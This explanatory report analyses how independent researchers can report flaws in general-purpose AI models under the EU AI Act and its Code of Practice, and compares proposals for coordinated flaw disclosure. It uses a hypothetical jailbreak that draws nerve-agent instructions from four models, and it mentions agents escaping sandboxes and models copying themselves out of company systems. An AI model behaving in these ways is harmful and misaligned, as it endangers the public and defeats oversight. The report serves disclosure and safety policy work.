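# External Researchers' Flaw Reports under the EU AI Act's Rules for General-Purpose AI Models

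## The AI Act's duties for the most capable models, and how a flaw differs from an incident

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Much of it covers finished products that use AI, but one chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models that can perform many different tasks and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers of the most capable of these models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. People outside those companies also find flaws in models, but it is less obvious what the rules offer them.

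Suppose a university researcher, with no contract with or invitation from any AI company, finds a wording that gets four leading models to explain how to make a nerve agent, though all four normally refuse. The researcher used ordinary paid accounts, has shared the answers with nobody, and wants to tell someone who can fix the problem before a person with worse intentions finds the same wording. This hypothetical case helps separate several things that are easily confused.

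The wording is a jailbreak, an input or technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. It works because the models have a flaw, meaning any property of a model that can lead to harm or make the model depart from its intended behaviour. A flaw need not involve security or have caused harm yet. The term is deliberately broad, so a model that gives worse medical advice to people who write in Polish also has a flaw, even though nobody has attacked it.

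A security vulnerability is narrower. It is a weakness that lets someone reach data, accounts or machines they have no right to, or put a service out of action, such as a bug that exposes other customers' conversations. It is less clear whether a jailbreak counts. A recital accompanying Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists "circumvention of safety measures" among the concerns of cybersecurity protection, which suggests that it does. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, suggests that it does not. It treats resistance to jailbreaking as a matter of safety and limits its security commitment to the unauthorised release, access or theft of models. Under the Code, companies are also meant to set up secure channels through which third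 parties can report "security issues", but a company that reads that phrase narrowly could still turn away a researcher reporting a jailbreak.

No incident has occurred in the researcher's case, because nobody has been harmed. If a stranger had used the same wording, made the agent and killed someone with it, the death would have made this a serious incident. Article 3(49) of the Act defines that term by the harm an event leads to: death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. If the police had caught the stranger with the finished agent before anyone breathed it, that would have been a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. The flaw is the same in all three cases. The researcher's experiment is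 hard to classify, since it shows that an incident could happen, which sounds like a near miss, but nothing was under way that could have hurt anyone.

An incident tends to come to light through its victims or damage, while a flaw can go unnoticed in a model for months until somebody looks for it. Samwald and colleagues recognise a related problem in one of the Code's recitals. Information about the events leading up to a serious incident is often scattered, and some of it may be gone by the time a company learns of the incident, so they ask companies to keep track of it beforehand.

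### Which models the duties cover

Under this chapter, only providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's highest tier, must report serious incidents. A provider is a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market. Under Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules apply wherever the company is based, so they cover American and Chinese developers that offer models in Europe. Systemic risk is defined as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models that significantly affects the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*).

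The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two ways a model can enter this tier. First, it may have "high impact capabilities", judged with appropriate technical tools and benchmarks. The Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines for these models takes this to mean capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic), a threshold the Commission can change as technology changes. Second, the Commission may decide that a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, an advisory body of 60 independent experts. A provider whose model qualifies must notify the Commission within two weeks, under the procedure in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*. If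 it does not, the Commission may designate the model anyway.

Computation is a convenient measure because a company can count it before anyone has tested the finished model, but it is a poor guide to how easily the model can be jailbroken. If one of the researcher's four models fell below the threshold and the Commission had not designated it, its provider would have no duty under this chapter to report even a death to the AI Office. The provider would still have the lighter duties that apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, such as keeping technical documentation and having a copyright policy.

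For models in the top tier, Article 55(1) adds four duties, which the law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), charted beside the lighter ones. The provider must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level;
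- keep track of, document and report serious incidents, and possible measures to correct them, without undue delay;
- maintain an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The researcher's jailbreak is relevant to most of these duties. Adversarial testing is the search for such flaws, and a provider that learns its model gives out nerve-agent recipes has to mitigate that risk. The reporting duty, however, covers only serious incidents, and none has occurred here. All four duties bind the provider, and Article 55 gives no role to an outsider who finds a flaw the provider's own testers missed. Any such role has to come from the Code or elsewhere.

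### The Code of Practice and its signatories

Article 55 is short, and the Code fills in the detail. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes the Code as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts in a process open to many stakeholders. It was published on 10 July 2025 in three separately written chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter, the one that matters to the researcher, is for the few providers whose models carry systemic risk.

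The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, former Member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, and Matthias Samwald chaired the working groups behind that chapter. Their vice-chairs were Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl, Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar, Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung. The chapter has ten commitments. Companies that sign it promise, among other things, to adopt a framework for managing systemic risks, to send the AI Office a Model Report on each model's risks and mitigations before release, to keep gathering information about the model after release, which the Code calls post-market monitoring, and to report serious incidents within set deadlines.

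In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (Euronews, 2025) had reported a higher number at the start. The reason for the drop is uncertain, because the Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code explains that some signatures take time to appear on the Commission's list and that signatories may withdraw at any time.

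Meta announced before the Code took effect that it would not sign. Wikipedia's article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* named Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek as major Chinese developers that had not signed either, and none of these four companies was on the Commission's list in September. Only signatories have agreed to the Code's commitments to people who report flaws, so a researcher's position may differ from model to model.

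### What a signature does in law

The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes signing as a signal that a provider intends to follow the Code. Signing also gives the provider a simpler way to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. The Commission tells providers to expect less paperwork and more legal certainty than with other methods.

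Samwald and colleagues state among the Code's objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A signatory that follows every measure could still, in principle, fail to convince the AI Office that it met Article 55. European harmonised standards, which are technical standards that EU standards bodies write at the Commission's request, give providers a stronger assurance. A provider that complies with one has a legal presumption of conformity for the duties the standard covers.

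A provider that has not signed the Code owes the same duties. Under the second paragraph of *Article 55*, it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. It is unclear how different those means may be in practice. Mätzler, whose firm represents general-purpose AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. This suggests that the Code works as a benchmark even for companies that refused to sign it, although they are legally required to satisfy only the Act.

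### The timetable, and what the Digital Omnibus changed

Under Article 113(b), the duties have applied since 2 August 2025, as the European Commission noted in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission, acting through the AI Office, may now request information and documents, obtain access to models to evaluate them, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

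The AI Office moved fairly quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. The AI Office has limited staff to follow up on the answers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts its evaluation unit at 36 people.

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into line (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). This exception matters less as companies replace their models, but it still applies. If the researcher's jailbreak also worked on a model from early 2025 that people still use, that model's provider would have months left before the duties applied to it.

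In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July. The amendment postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change Articles 51 to 55, the start date in Article 113(b) or the rule for older models in Article 111(3), so the top tier, its four duties and its timetable are the same as before.

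The Omnibus slightly changed the Code's status by removing the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes its assessment. In recital 41, the legislators explain that a formal act is unnecessary because codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. Providers may still rely on a code the Commission has found adequate. (The recital cites Article 54(2) for this, apparently a slip for Article 55(2).) For researchers, this means the Code's promises remain the signatories' own undertakings, and the Commission can no longer use an approval act to give them wider force.

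One addition does concern jailbreaks directly. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems designed for other purposes if they can foreseeably and reproducibly produce such output and lack reasonable safeguards, including measures "to correct observed or reported misuse". Under recital 12, this extends to reports that someone has bypassed the safeguards. A company that ignored a report of a working jailbreak of this kind could therefore break the law even if no serious incident had occurred. But the rule covers only this sort of material, and it does not specify how a report should reach the company or what happens to the person who sends it.

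How the rules apply to the nerve-agent jailbreak depends on how one reads Article 55 and the Code, and people read them differently. One view is that the Code already gives outside researchers a route, because it lists reporting channels among its monitoring methods and protects some testers from retaliation. Another is that flaws need their own reporting system, as a group of researchers proposed in 2025, because waiting for incidents means learning of problems too late. A third is that the law should require reports only of serious harm, and that companies and researchers should handle flaws between themselves.

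These views differ on whether a provider must report a flaw that has harmed no one, which researchers are safe from lawsuits and account bans when they look for flaws, and whether a public authority will accept a report from the person who found the flaw.

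## The view that the Code of Practice gives outside researchers a route

On this view, outside researchers already have a route for reporting flaws, because companies that sign the Code promise to take in information from outsiders. Signatories promise to consider reporting channels and bug bounties (standing offers to pay outsiders for reports of flaws) when they monitor a released model (Measure 3.5), to help third parties report information about serious incidents (Measure 9.1), and to provide secure channels for reports of security issues (Appendix 4.5). If this is right, the researcher with the nerve-agent jailbreak needs no new law as long as signatories keep these promises.

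HackerOne, an American company that runs bug bounties and vulnerability reporting programmes for other companies, has come close to making this case in public. It commented on the Code's second draft on 15 January 2025, according to its *Public Policy* page. After the final text came out, two of its policy staff, Booth and Woolslayer (2025), wrote in *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* that HackerOne had pressed for vulnerability disclosure, bug bounties and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and that the text included many of its recommendations. Enterprise Security Tech's *EU’s Draft AI Code Draws HackerOne’s Praise for Red-Teaming and Bug Bounties* (2025) reported that Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, was pleased that the Code "retains" frequent red teaming, secure channels for third parties to report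 security issues, competitive bug bounties and internal whistleblower policies.

Booth and Woolslayer concluded that such practices are "no longer optional" for advanced AI. That is too strong, since companies choose whether to sign the Code and it gives several of these practices only as examples. They also wrote that signatories would enjoy a presumption of conformity with the Act, but that presumption comes from meeting harmonised standards, not from signing the Code. HackerOne has a commercial interest in these claims because it sells the services it was recommending.

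HackerOne had reason to be pleased with the Code, which includes bug bounties in two places. In January 2026 the company was still asking NIST, the US standards agency, to include them. Its *Comments on NIST Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objected that NIST's preliminary draft covered AI red teaming and vulnerability disclosure but left out bug bounties for AI-specific vulnerabilities. However, HackerOne does not seem to think the Code settles the matter. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets backed the researchers who proposed a separate system for AI flaws.

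Neither Cohen's statement nor the post by Booth and Woolslayer mentions Measure 3.5 or Measure 9.1, which matter more to someone who has found a jailbreak than the security provisions HackerOne praised.

### Reporting channels as a form of monitoring

Under Measure 3.5, signatories "will conduct appropriate post-market monitoring" to check whether a released model's systemic risks are still acceptable. Samwald and colleagues give eleven example methods. Several would suit an outside researcher, including "(anonymous) reporting channels", "(serious) incident reporting forms", bug bounties, and support for scientific study of the model in collaboration with independent researchers. The brackets mean that a channel need not be anonymous and that a form may accept incidents that are not serious.

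The obligation attached to this list is weak. A signatory must "take into account" the example methods in its monitoring, so it has to consider a reporting channel but may decide against one. A company that relied on automated analysis of its logs, feedback from ordinary users and a public leaderboard could say it had considered the whole list and chosen from it.

A defender of the Code can reasonably reply that the monitoring as a whole must be appropriate, which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary to achieve the purpose of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Logs record what users type, but a good jailbreak may look like ordinary conversation until somebody explains what it does. A signatory that gave outsiders no way to explain it might struggle to show that its monitoring was suitable. It would also need a record of its reasoning, because under Measure 10.1 signatories keep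 track of the key decisions in their risk management and give this information to the AI Office on request. Signatories also accept, in one of the recitals, that every measure should be read in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, which favours a generous reading where the text is unclear.

The Code is firmer about what a company does with information it already has. Under Measure 1.2, signatories use the results of monitoring to decide whether to examine a risk more closely or repeat the full assessment. If they find that a risk is no longer acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires them to act, for example by restricting or withdrawing the model or adding safeguards, and then to assess it again. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are sufficiently robust against jailbreaking, so a reliable jailbreak is evidence that a model's safeguards may not meet that requirement.

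This helps the nerve-agent researcher in particular. The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The first includes significantly lowering the barriers for people who want to make such weapons. A signatory that did nothing with the researcher's report would find it hard to reconcile that with its commitments, at least if the model's answers were accurate and detailed enough to be of real use.

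The researcher who finds that a model gives worse medical advice in Polish is in a weaker position. Samwald and colleagues name non-discrimination and public health among the areas where companies should look for further systemic risks, but each company uses the process in Measure 2.1 to decide whether such a problem is a systemic risk in its own model. If the company decides it is not, Measure 3.5 does not require the company to gather reports about the problem.

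Even for the nerve-agent jailbreak, Measure 3.5 offers the person who sends the report very little. Companies do not promise to acknowledge the report, reply to it, say what they did about it or credit the finder. In a note to the March 2025 draft, the drafters summarised the similar rights that EU whistleblower law gives employees, including an acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months, but they gave outsiders no equivalent.

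The firmest promises in Measure 3.5 are to independent external evaluators, whom the company chooses from applicants. Signatories will give an adequate number of these evaluators free access to their models, publish the selection criteria, and not retaliate against them for testing or publishing under certain conditions. The researcher in the example is outside this group, having opened four accounts and started entering prompts without applying.

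### Information about serious incidents

Commitment 9 uses stronger verbs but covers only serious incidents. Signatories "will consider" the methods in Measure 3.5 again, this time to keep track of information about these incidents. Under Measure 9.1 they also "will" review other sources, including police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. So a researcher who publishes a paper related to a serious incident has some claim on the company's attention, even without using a reporting channel.

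Measure 9.1 also commits signatories to help users, business customers and "other third parties" report such information, either to the signatory or to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities. Outside researchers clearly count as third parties. But the help consists of informing people of direct reporting channels, "if available", so signatories don't promise to create one. Because the measure lists the signatory and the authorities as alternatives, a signatory with no form of its own could probably comply by directing people to the AI Office. If the AI Office had no channel for them either, the signatory would have none to tell them about.

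All of this concerns "relevant information about serious incidents", and in the researcher's case there has been no incident. A defender of the view could cite the recital about keeping track of information before a serious incident occurs, since an unfixed jailbreak is plausibly such information. This is a good argument for a company that wants to accept the report and needs to justify spending money on the process. It is weaker against a company that refuses, because the recital explains why signatories should have processes in place but does not widen what Measure 9.1 makes them collect from third parties.

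Measure 9.1 covers the report once the researcher can link the flaw to a serious incident. Suppose a newspaper reports a poisoning in which the attacker used a chatbot, and the researcher recognises the wording in the published messages. The company would need the researcher's information, because Measure 9.2 requires its account of the root cause to include the inputs that led to the harmful output and any way in which someone got round its safeguards. The researcher could have supplied both before the poisoning, but at that point Measure 9.1 gave the company no clear duty to help with the report.

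### The channel for security issues

Appendix 4.5 comes closest to requiring a reporting channel. Signatories "will" obtain assurance that their security works by adopting measures that achieve seven objectives. One is to make security issues easier to report, through "secure communication channels for third parties". Another is to check network software through competitive bug bounties, in which members of the public test a company's internet-facing systems. Signatories run the bounties "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks", but that qualification does not apply to the reporting channel.

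Measure 6.2 lets a signatory replace a listed measure with an alternative that achieves the same objective, and Measure 7.3 requires it to justify the alternative to the AI Office in its Model Report. A company would probably need some kind of channel to make reporting easier, so an alternative would probably differ only in form, such as a web page instead of an encrypted mailbox. The view that the Code provides a route is therefore largely right for a researcher who finds a way into a company's servers.

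It is less clear whether jailbreaks count as "security issues", because the glossary does not define the term. A researcher could argue that the term is broad enough to include them. Commitment 6, to which Appendix 4.5 belongs, cites recital 115 of the AI Act as part of its legal basis, and that recital mentions circumvention of safety measures. Together with the instruction to read the Code in light of its purpose, this gives some support to the view that a company should accept reports of jailbreaks through its security channel.

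The structure of the Code is evidence against this view. Commitment 6 covers only unauthorised release, access and theft, while jailbreaking appears in Measure 5.1, under safety mitigations, alongside measures such as filtering outputs and training a model to refuse. The list of sources of systemic risk has separate entries for vulnerability to the removal of guardrails, vulnerability to theft and poor infrastructure security. Model Reports also describe safety and security mitigations under separate points. None of the eight examples of safety mitigations in Measure 5.1 is a general channel for the public to report that a safeguard has failed. The closest is incident monitoring tools for AI agents, which serve another purpose.

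The narrow reading therefore fits the text better. It also makes HackerOne's praise weaker evidence. Apart from the whistleblower policies, every item that Cohen welcomed matches a line in Appendix 4.5. Even the "frequent red-teaming" there is meant to test network and physical access and find security gaps. Red teaming of what a model will do for its users appears in Measure 3.2, as an example of how companies evaluate models.

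Some jailbreaks would count as security issues on either reading. If the same kind of wording got a coding agent to break out of its sandbox, the isolated environment it runs in, and copy files from the company's servers, the researcher would have found a route to unauthorised access. Samwald and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out of a company's systems as an insider threat, and they list sandboxes among the defences. A model that explains how to make a nerve agent gives nobody access to anything the company owns, so two researchers could use nearly identical techniques and only one of them would have a reporting channel under the Code.

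Commitment 6 also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download, presumably because there is little point in guarding a model against theft when a better one is free. But the exemption also removes a signatory's promise to offer a channel for security issues with that model, including flaws that have nothing to do with theft. As downloadable models improve, more closed models will qualify. The effect on researchers is probably smaller than it looks, because a company usually runs one reporting channel for everything and needs it as long as any of its models is still covered. The exemption matters most for a company whose models are all less capable than the best downloadable one.

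The commitment also ends for any model once its developer releases the parameters or securely deletes them. Released parameters no longer need protection from theft, but people can still jailbreak the model. Its developer still has to monitor it under Measure 3.5 and keep its safeguards appropriate under Measure 5.1, taking into account how it was released. So for an open model, the researcher can rely only on the weaker promise about example methods. The company can fix the next version but cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

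### How the wording changed between drafts

The chairs and vice-chairs wrote three drafts before the final Code. HackerOne was one of hundreds of contributors. In their opening statement to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs counted 427 submissions to the initial consultation, 354 responses to a survey on the first draft and 336 on the second. Their notes attribute many changes to "stakeholders" but rarely name them. The final Code has no such notes, so the reasons for the last round of changes mostly have to be inferred.

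The Commission published the Code's first draft on 14 November 2024 (*Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* highlighted external testing and two central safety documents for each provider of a systemic-risk model. The law firm A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice* (2024) listed assessments by independent experts, procedures for reporting serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. The Code thus included outside examination of models and incident reporting by companies from its first draft.

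The second draft followed on 19 December 2024 (European Commission's timeline). It required monitoring after release only for risks in the highest tier, and it "encouraged" signatories to consider methods such as anonymous reporting channels (European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). It was stricter about external evaluators, whom companies were to give "non-restrictive" access to released models.

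*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, opposed that phrase, arguing that the access went far beyond current practice, in which companies admit selected testers under strict security and confidentiality rules. The paper asked the drafters to recognise other approaches, including external research, responsible disclosure and bug bounties. Bounties therefore had support from both a company that runs them and critics who wanted lighter duties and saw bounties as an alternative to opening up the models. On monitoring, the same paper argued that companies need only receive and investigate reports from businesses that build or deploy systems with their models, which would have left out independent researchers.

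The third draft, in March 2025, dropped the demand for non-restrictive access. The chairs said that access through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model, would be sufficient, and that companies could set stricter criteria for more sensitive versions. Signatories were also to run a research programme with free API credits and to "contribute to a legal and technical safe harbour regime", meaning protections for researchers who follow stated rules.

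The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* turned encouragement to consider reporting channels into a duty to consider them, along with other methods such as incident report forms and bug bounties. The chairs stressed that signatories could "pick and choose" among the methods. After complaints that the second draft was too prescriptive, they set only a general goal for security and offered secure reporting channels and bug bounties as "illustrative examples" of how to reach it.

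*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, another unsigned position paper from the lobby register, asked the chairs to remove near misses from incident reports, arguing that their scope was unclear and that the Act covers only confirmed incidents. It also called for external assessment to be optional, and again suggested responsible disclosure and bug bounties as flexible ways of working with outsiders.

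The final text moved in several directions at once:

| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels, incident forms and bug bounties for monitoring | Signatories "shall consider" various methods, with these as examples | Monitoring must "take into account" example methods, including these |
| Reviewing research papers and helping third parties report incident information | Two of several example methods | Signatories "will" do both |
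| Secure channels and bug bounties for security | Illustrative examples | Signatories adopt them or justify an alternative that meets the same objective |
| Near misses in a serious incident report | Any known near miss before a similar incident | Patterns that seem connected to the incident, with near-miss data as an example |
| Testers after release | A research programme with free API credits, and a contribution to a safe harbour regime | Free access for an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators, and a promise not to retaliate |
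| Employees who inform the authorities | A commitment not to retaliate, and a yearly reminder of an AI Office mailbox, if one exists | Non-retaliation as one example of a healthy risk culture, with no mailbox |
| Keeping incident records | 36 months | Five years |

For someone trying to get a report to a company, the final text is mostly an improvement. The change to Measure 9.1 is the clearest gain, because a company could previously have chosen other methods and ignored research papers. However, the final text keeps the words "if available" from the March draft. The longer retention period also helps a little. The second draft set it at 12 months, which stakeholders thought too short. A company must now keep the information it gathers about serious incidents, including what third parties send, for five years.

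The final Code is firmer than the March draft on security channels and bounties, but it narrows the bounties from security testing in general to public-facing endpoints, where they serve to check network software. It also adds an exemption for models weaker than a downloadable one.

The third draft asked companies to follow outside standards such as NIST 800-53, a US catalogue of security controls, and pointed to particular controls in it. One of them, RA-5(11), calls for a public channel for receiving vulnerability reports. The final Appendix 4.5 has no such reference, which is a less visible loss. The position paper on the second draft had also suggested ISO 29147 and ISO 30111, which cover how a company receives vulnerability reports from outside and how it handles them. The final Code names neither, so it provides for a channel without a benchmark for how well it should work. That seems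 like a missed chance, since even a paper arguing for lighter rules supported relying on these standards.

Critics of near-miss reporting got part of what they wanted. Signatories no longer have to list every known near miss that came before a serious incident, but the Code now gives near misses as an example of a reason to update a Model Report.

The changes for testers are more mixed. Each signatory now makes its own safe harbour promise, whereas the earlier wording referred to a safe harbour "regime", which suggested something that companies would build together. Samwald and colleagues also added a condition that evaluators must not deliberately use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public, and they lengthened the normal limit on delaying publication from 30 days to 30 business days. But access now explicitly includes a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning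 it writes before answering, where one is available.

The treatment of flaws also changed slightly between the third draft and the final text. Under the third draft, a company could skip external assessment of a new model if it was as safe as an existing one, but only if nobody had shown the existing model to have "material safety or security flaws". A published jailbreak could have disqualified the existing model as a comparison. Under the final text, the existing model is disqualified if there are reasonable grounds to believe that its systemic risks are unacceptable. An outsider's finding still counts as evidence, but it has to show more than that a flaw exists.

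It is uncertain how much of this was due to HackerOne. The company commented between the second and third drafts, and the third draft had the channels and bounties it favours, which is why Cohen could say the final version retained them. But others had also asked for bounties, and in their note on the security section, the chairs credit only general feedback about prescriptiveness. Booth and Woolslayer claim only that the text reflects many of the company's recommendations.

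### What signatories have set up

Few of these promises require signatories to publish anything. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing external evaluators, and the promise not to retaliate presupposes a publicly available procedure for responsible vulnerability disclosure. They must also publish summaries of their safety frameworks and Model Reports where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. They do not have to publish a list of the reporting channels they considered under Measure 3.5, although a company that wants to tell third parties about a channel under Measure 9.1 would in practice have to put the details where people can find them.

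There is little public evidence of what signatories have set up in response to the Code. As of December 2026, there appears to be no common list of their reporting channels, and no clear public example of a signatory creating an incident form because of the Code or directing outside researchers to the AI Office. Some companies had bug bounties and security mailboxes before the Code existed, so these channels alone do not show that the Code had any effect.

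HackerOne's own examples also don't show that a frontier model's developer would consider a jailbreak report from a researcher it hadn't invited. Booth and Woolslayer wrote in July 2025, before the Act's duties for general-purpose AI models applied, that HackerOne supports Anthropic and Snap with red teaming and that Adobe, Cloudflare and Zoom use its bug bounties. Of the five, only Anthropic develops frontier models, and its example is red teaming, in which a company arranges for people to attack its systems.

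Signatories may have kept their promises despite the lack of public evidence. A company can comply with Measure 3.5 by considering a reporting channel and choosing something else, and the AI Office sees fuller Model Reports than the public does. The AI Office could find out fairly easily how much difference the Code has made by asking each signatory which channels it has, whether they accept reports of jailbreaks and, if not, why it thought its monitoring was adequate without them. Measure 10.1 already commits signatories to keep the records they would need to answer.

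Until someone publishes such answers, the researcher with the nerve-agent jailbreak has to search each of the four companies' websites. The vulnerability disclosure policy is the sensible place to start, but a company may have written it for problems like stolen data and broken servers, so the researcher would need to check whether it also covers a model's outputs.

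## The view that flaws need a reporting system of their own

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, aims to solve the problem of a researcher who has to search four companies' websites to report one jailbreak. It appeared in March 2025, two days after the Code's third draft, while the European Commission was still collecting comments on the draft. Its 34 authors came from 24 organisations and included computer scientists, lawyers and security specialists. Among them were Cohen and Sherrets of HackerOne and people from Google and Microsoft, which later signed the Code. Another author, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair of one of the Code's working groups, so at least one of the drafters knew the proposals well, though this doesn't show that he argued for them there.

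*In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* starts from the limits of companies' own testing. In a talk of the same title, Longpre (2025) estimated that about a billion people use general-purpose AI, in tens of languages, and doubted that the companies' testing teams had a fluent speaker of each. A Polish doctor is more likely than an engineer in California to notice that a model gives worse medical advice in Polish. Longpre saw outside testing as an addition to in-house testing, because a company's own staff have deeper access to the model. The paper proposes a standard flaw report, protections and rewards from developers for people who find flaws, and a centre that passes reports on to everyone affected.

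### What a flaw report contains

Longpre and Appel summarise the proposed form in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. The reporter names the system, describes the flaw, explains how to reproduce it and lists the policies it violates. The report also includes timestamps and tags that help the recipient decide what to fix first. If the flaw is in a model's output, they recommend adding statistics on how often the bad output appears in response to relevant prompts. Model outputs are partly random, so a screenshot of one bad answer proves little. The researcher with the nerve-agent jailbreak might enter the wording a hundred times in each of the four models and report how many times each gave a full answer.

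*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a working version, an open-source web form on which people can report any flaw in any AI system. The reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question ends the submission, because possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime, and the site directs the reporter to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine whether the report is classed as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. The nerve-agent jailbreak has hurt nobody but could help a poisoner, so it would presumably count as a vulnerability, and the Polish medical flaw would presumably count as a hazard. The form accepts both, but neither fits comfortably into the Code's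 channel for security issues.

Six fields are required: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the class of flaw, a description, the categories of impact and the time. Contact details are optional, so people can report anonymously. Reporters can fill in up to 30 fields, including steps to reproduce the flaw, supporting files, the people affected, and a session identifier that lets the company find the conversation in its logs.

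The longer form exists because developers asked for more detail. They told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know exactly which system failed, since "Claude", for example, can mean several versions and modes, which people may reach through Anthropic's website, an API or another company's product. Recipients also wanted to know whether the finder had published the flaw or was about to, since that determines how urgent it is. Of the 12 existing reporting systems Longpre and colleagues surveyed, only Google's and that of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a vulnerability coordinator at Carnegie Mellon University, asked for this.

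### Protections, bounties and a coordination centre

Developers' terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which, read broadly, cover much of what a tester does. Longpre and Appel want developers to publish rules of engagement for researchers and to promise not to take legal action unless there is evidence that someone broke them. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), the rules would require researchers to do no harm to users, protect privacy and report responsibly. The article also describes a safe harbour that is technical as well as legal, so that a company would not ban a researcher's account for testing within the rules.

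Developers would also run reporting programmes, with bounties, for flaws of every kind. Many bounties that cover AI systems pay only for security flaws, and the paper proposes extending them to safety and trustworthiness flaws. The finder should be able to report anonymously and stay in contact while the company reproduces and fixes the flaw. Many companies offer only an email address, which Longpre and Appel consider inadequate for such exchanges, as does a co-author writing for Bugcrowd. Bugcrowd is a bug bounty platform that, like HackerOne, sells the kind of interface the paper recommends.

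The most ambitious proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center. It would receive flaw reports and pass them to everyone who can help with a fix, such as suppliers of training data, model developers, sites that host models, makers of apps built on them, and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw later. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the length of the delay and handle requests to extend it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) both recommend such a centre. The second paper describes how recipients could subscribe to tags. For example, Meta might subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3", one of its models, and a government agency to reports tagged as affecting cybersecurity.

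With such a centre, the researcher would file one report, and the centre would send it to the four developers and to any others whose models might share the flaw. The researcher would not need to know who the others were. No outsider could compile a full list, because many companies use somebody else's model in their products without disclosing it.

Software security has had something similar for decades. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes how, since 1988, CERT/CC has taken in reports of software vulnerabilities, arranged fixes among the affected companies and published advisories afterwards. Because several companies and an outside body know about the flaw, no single company can suppress it indefinitely.

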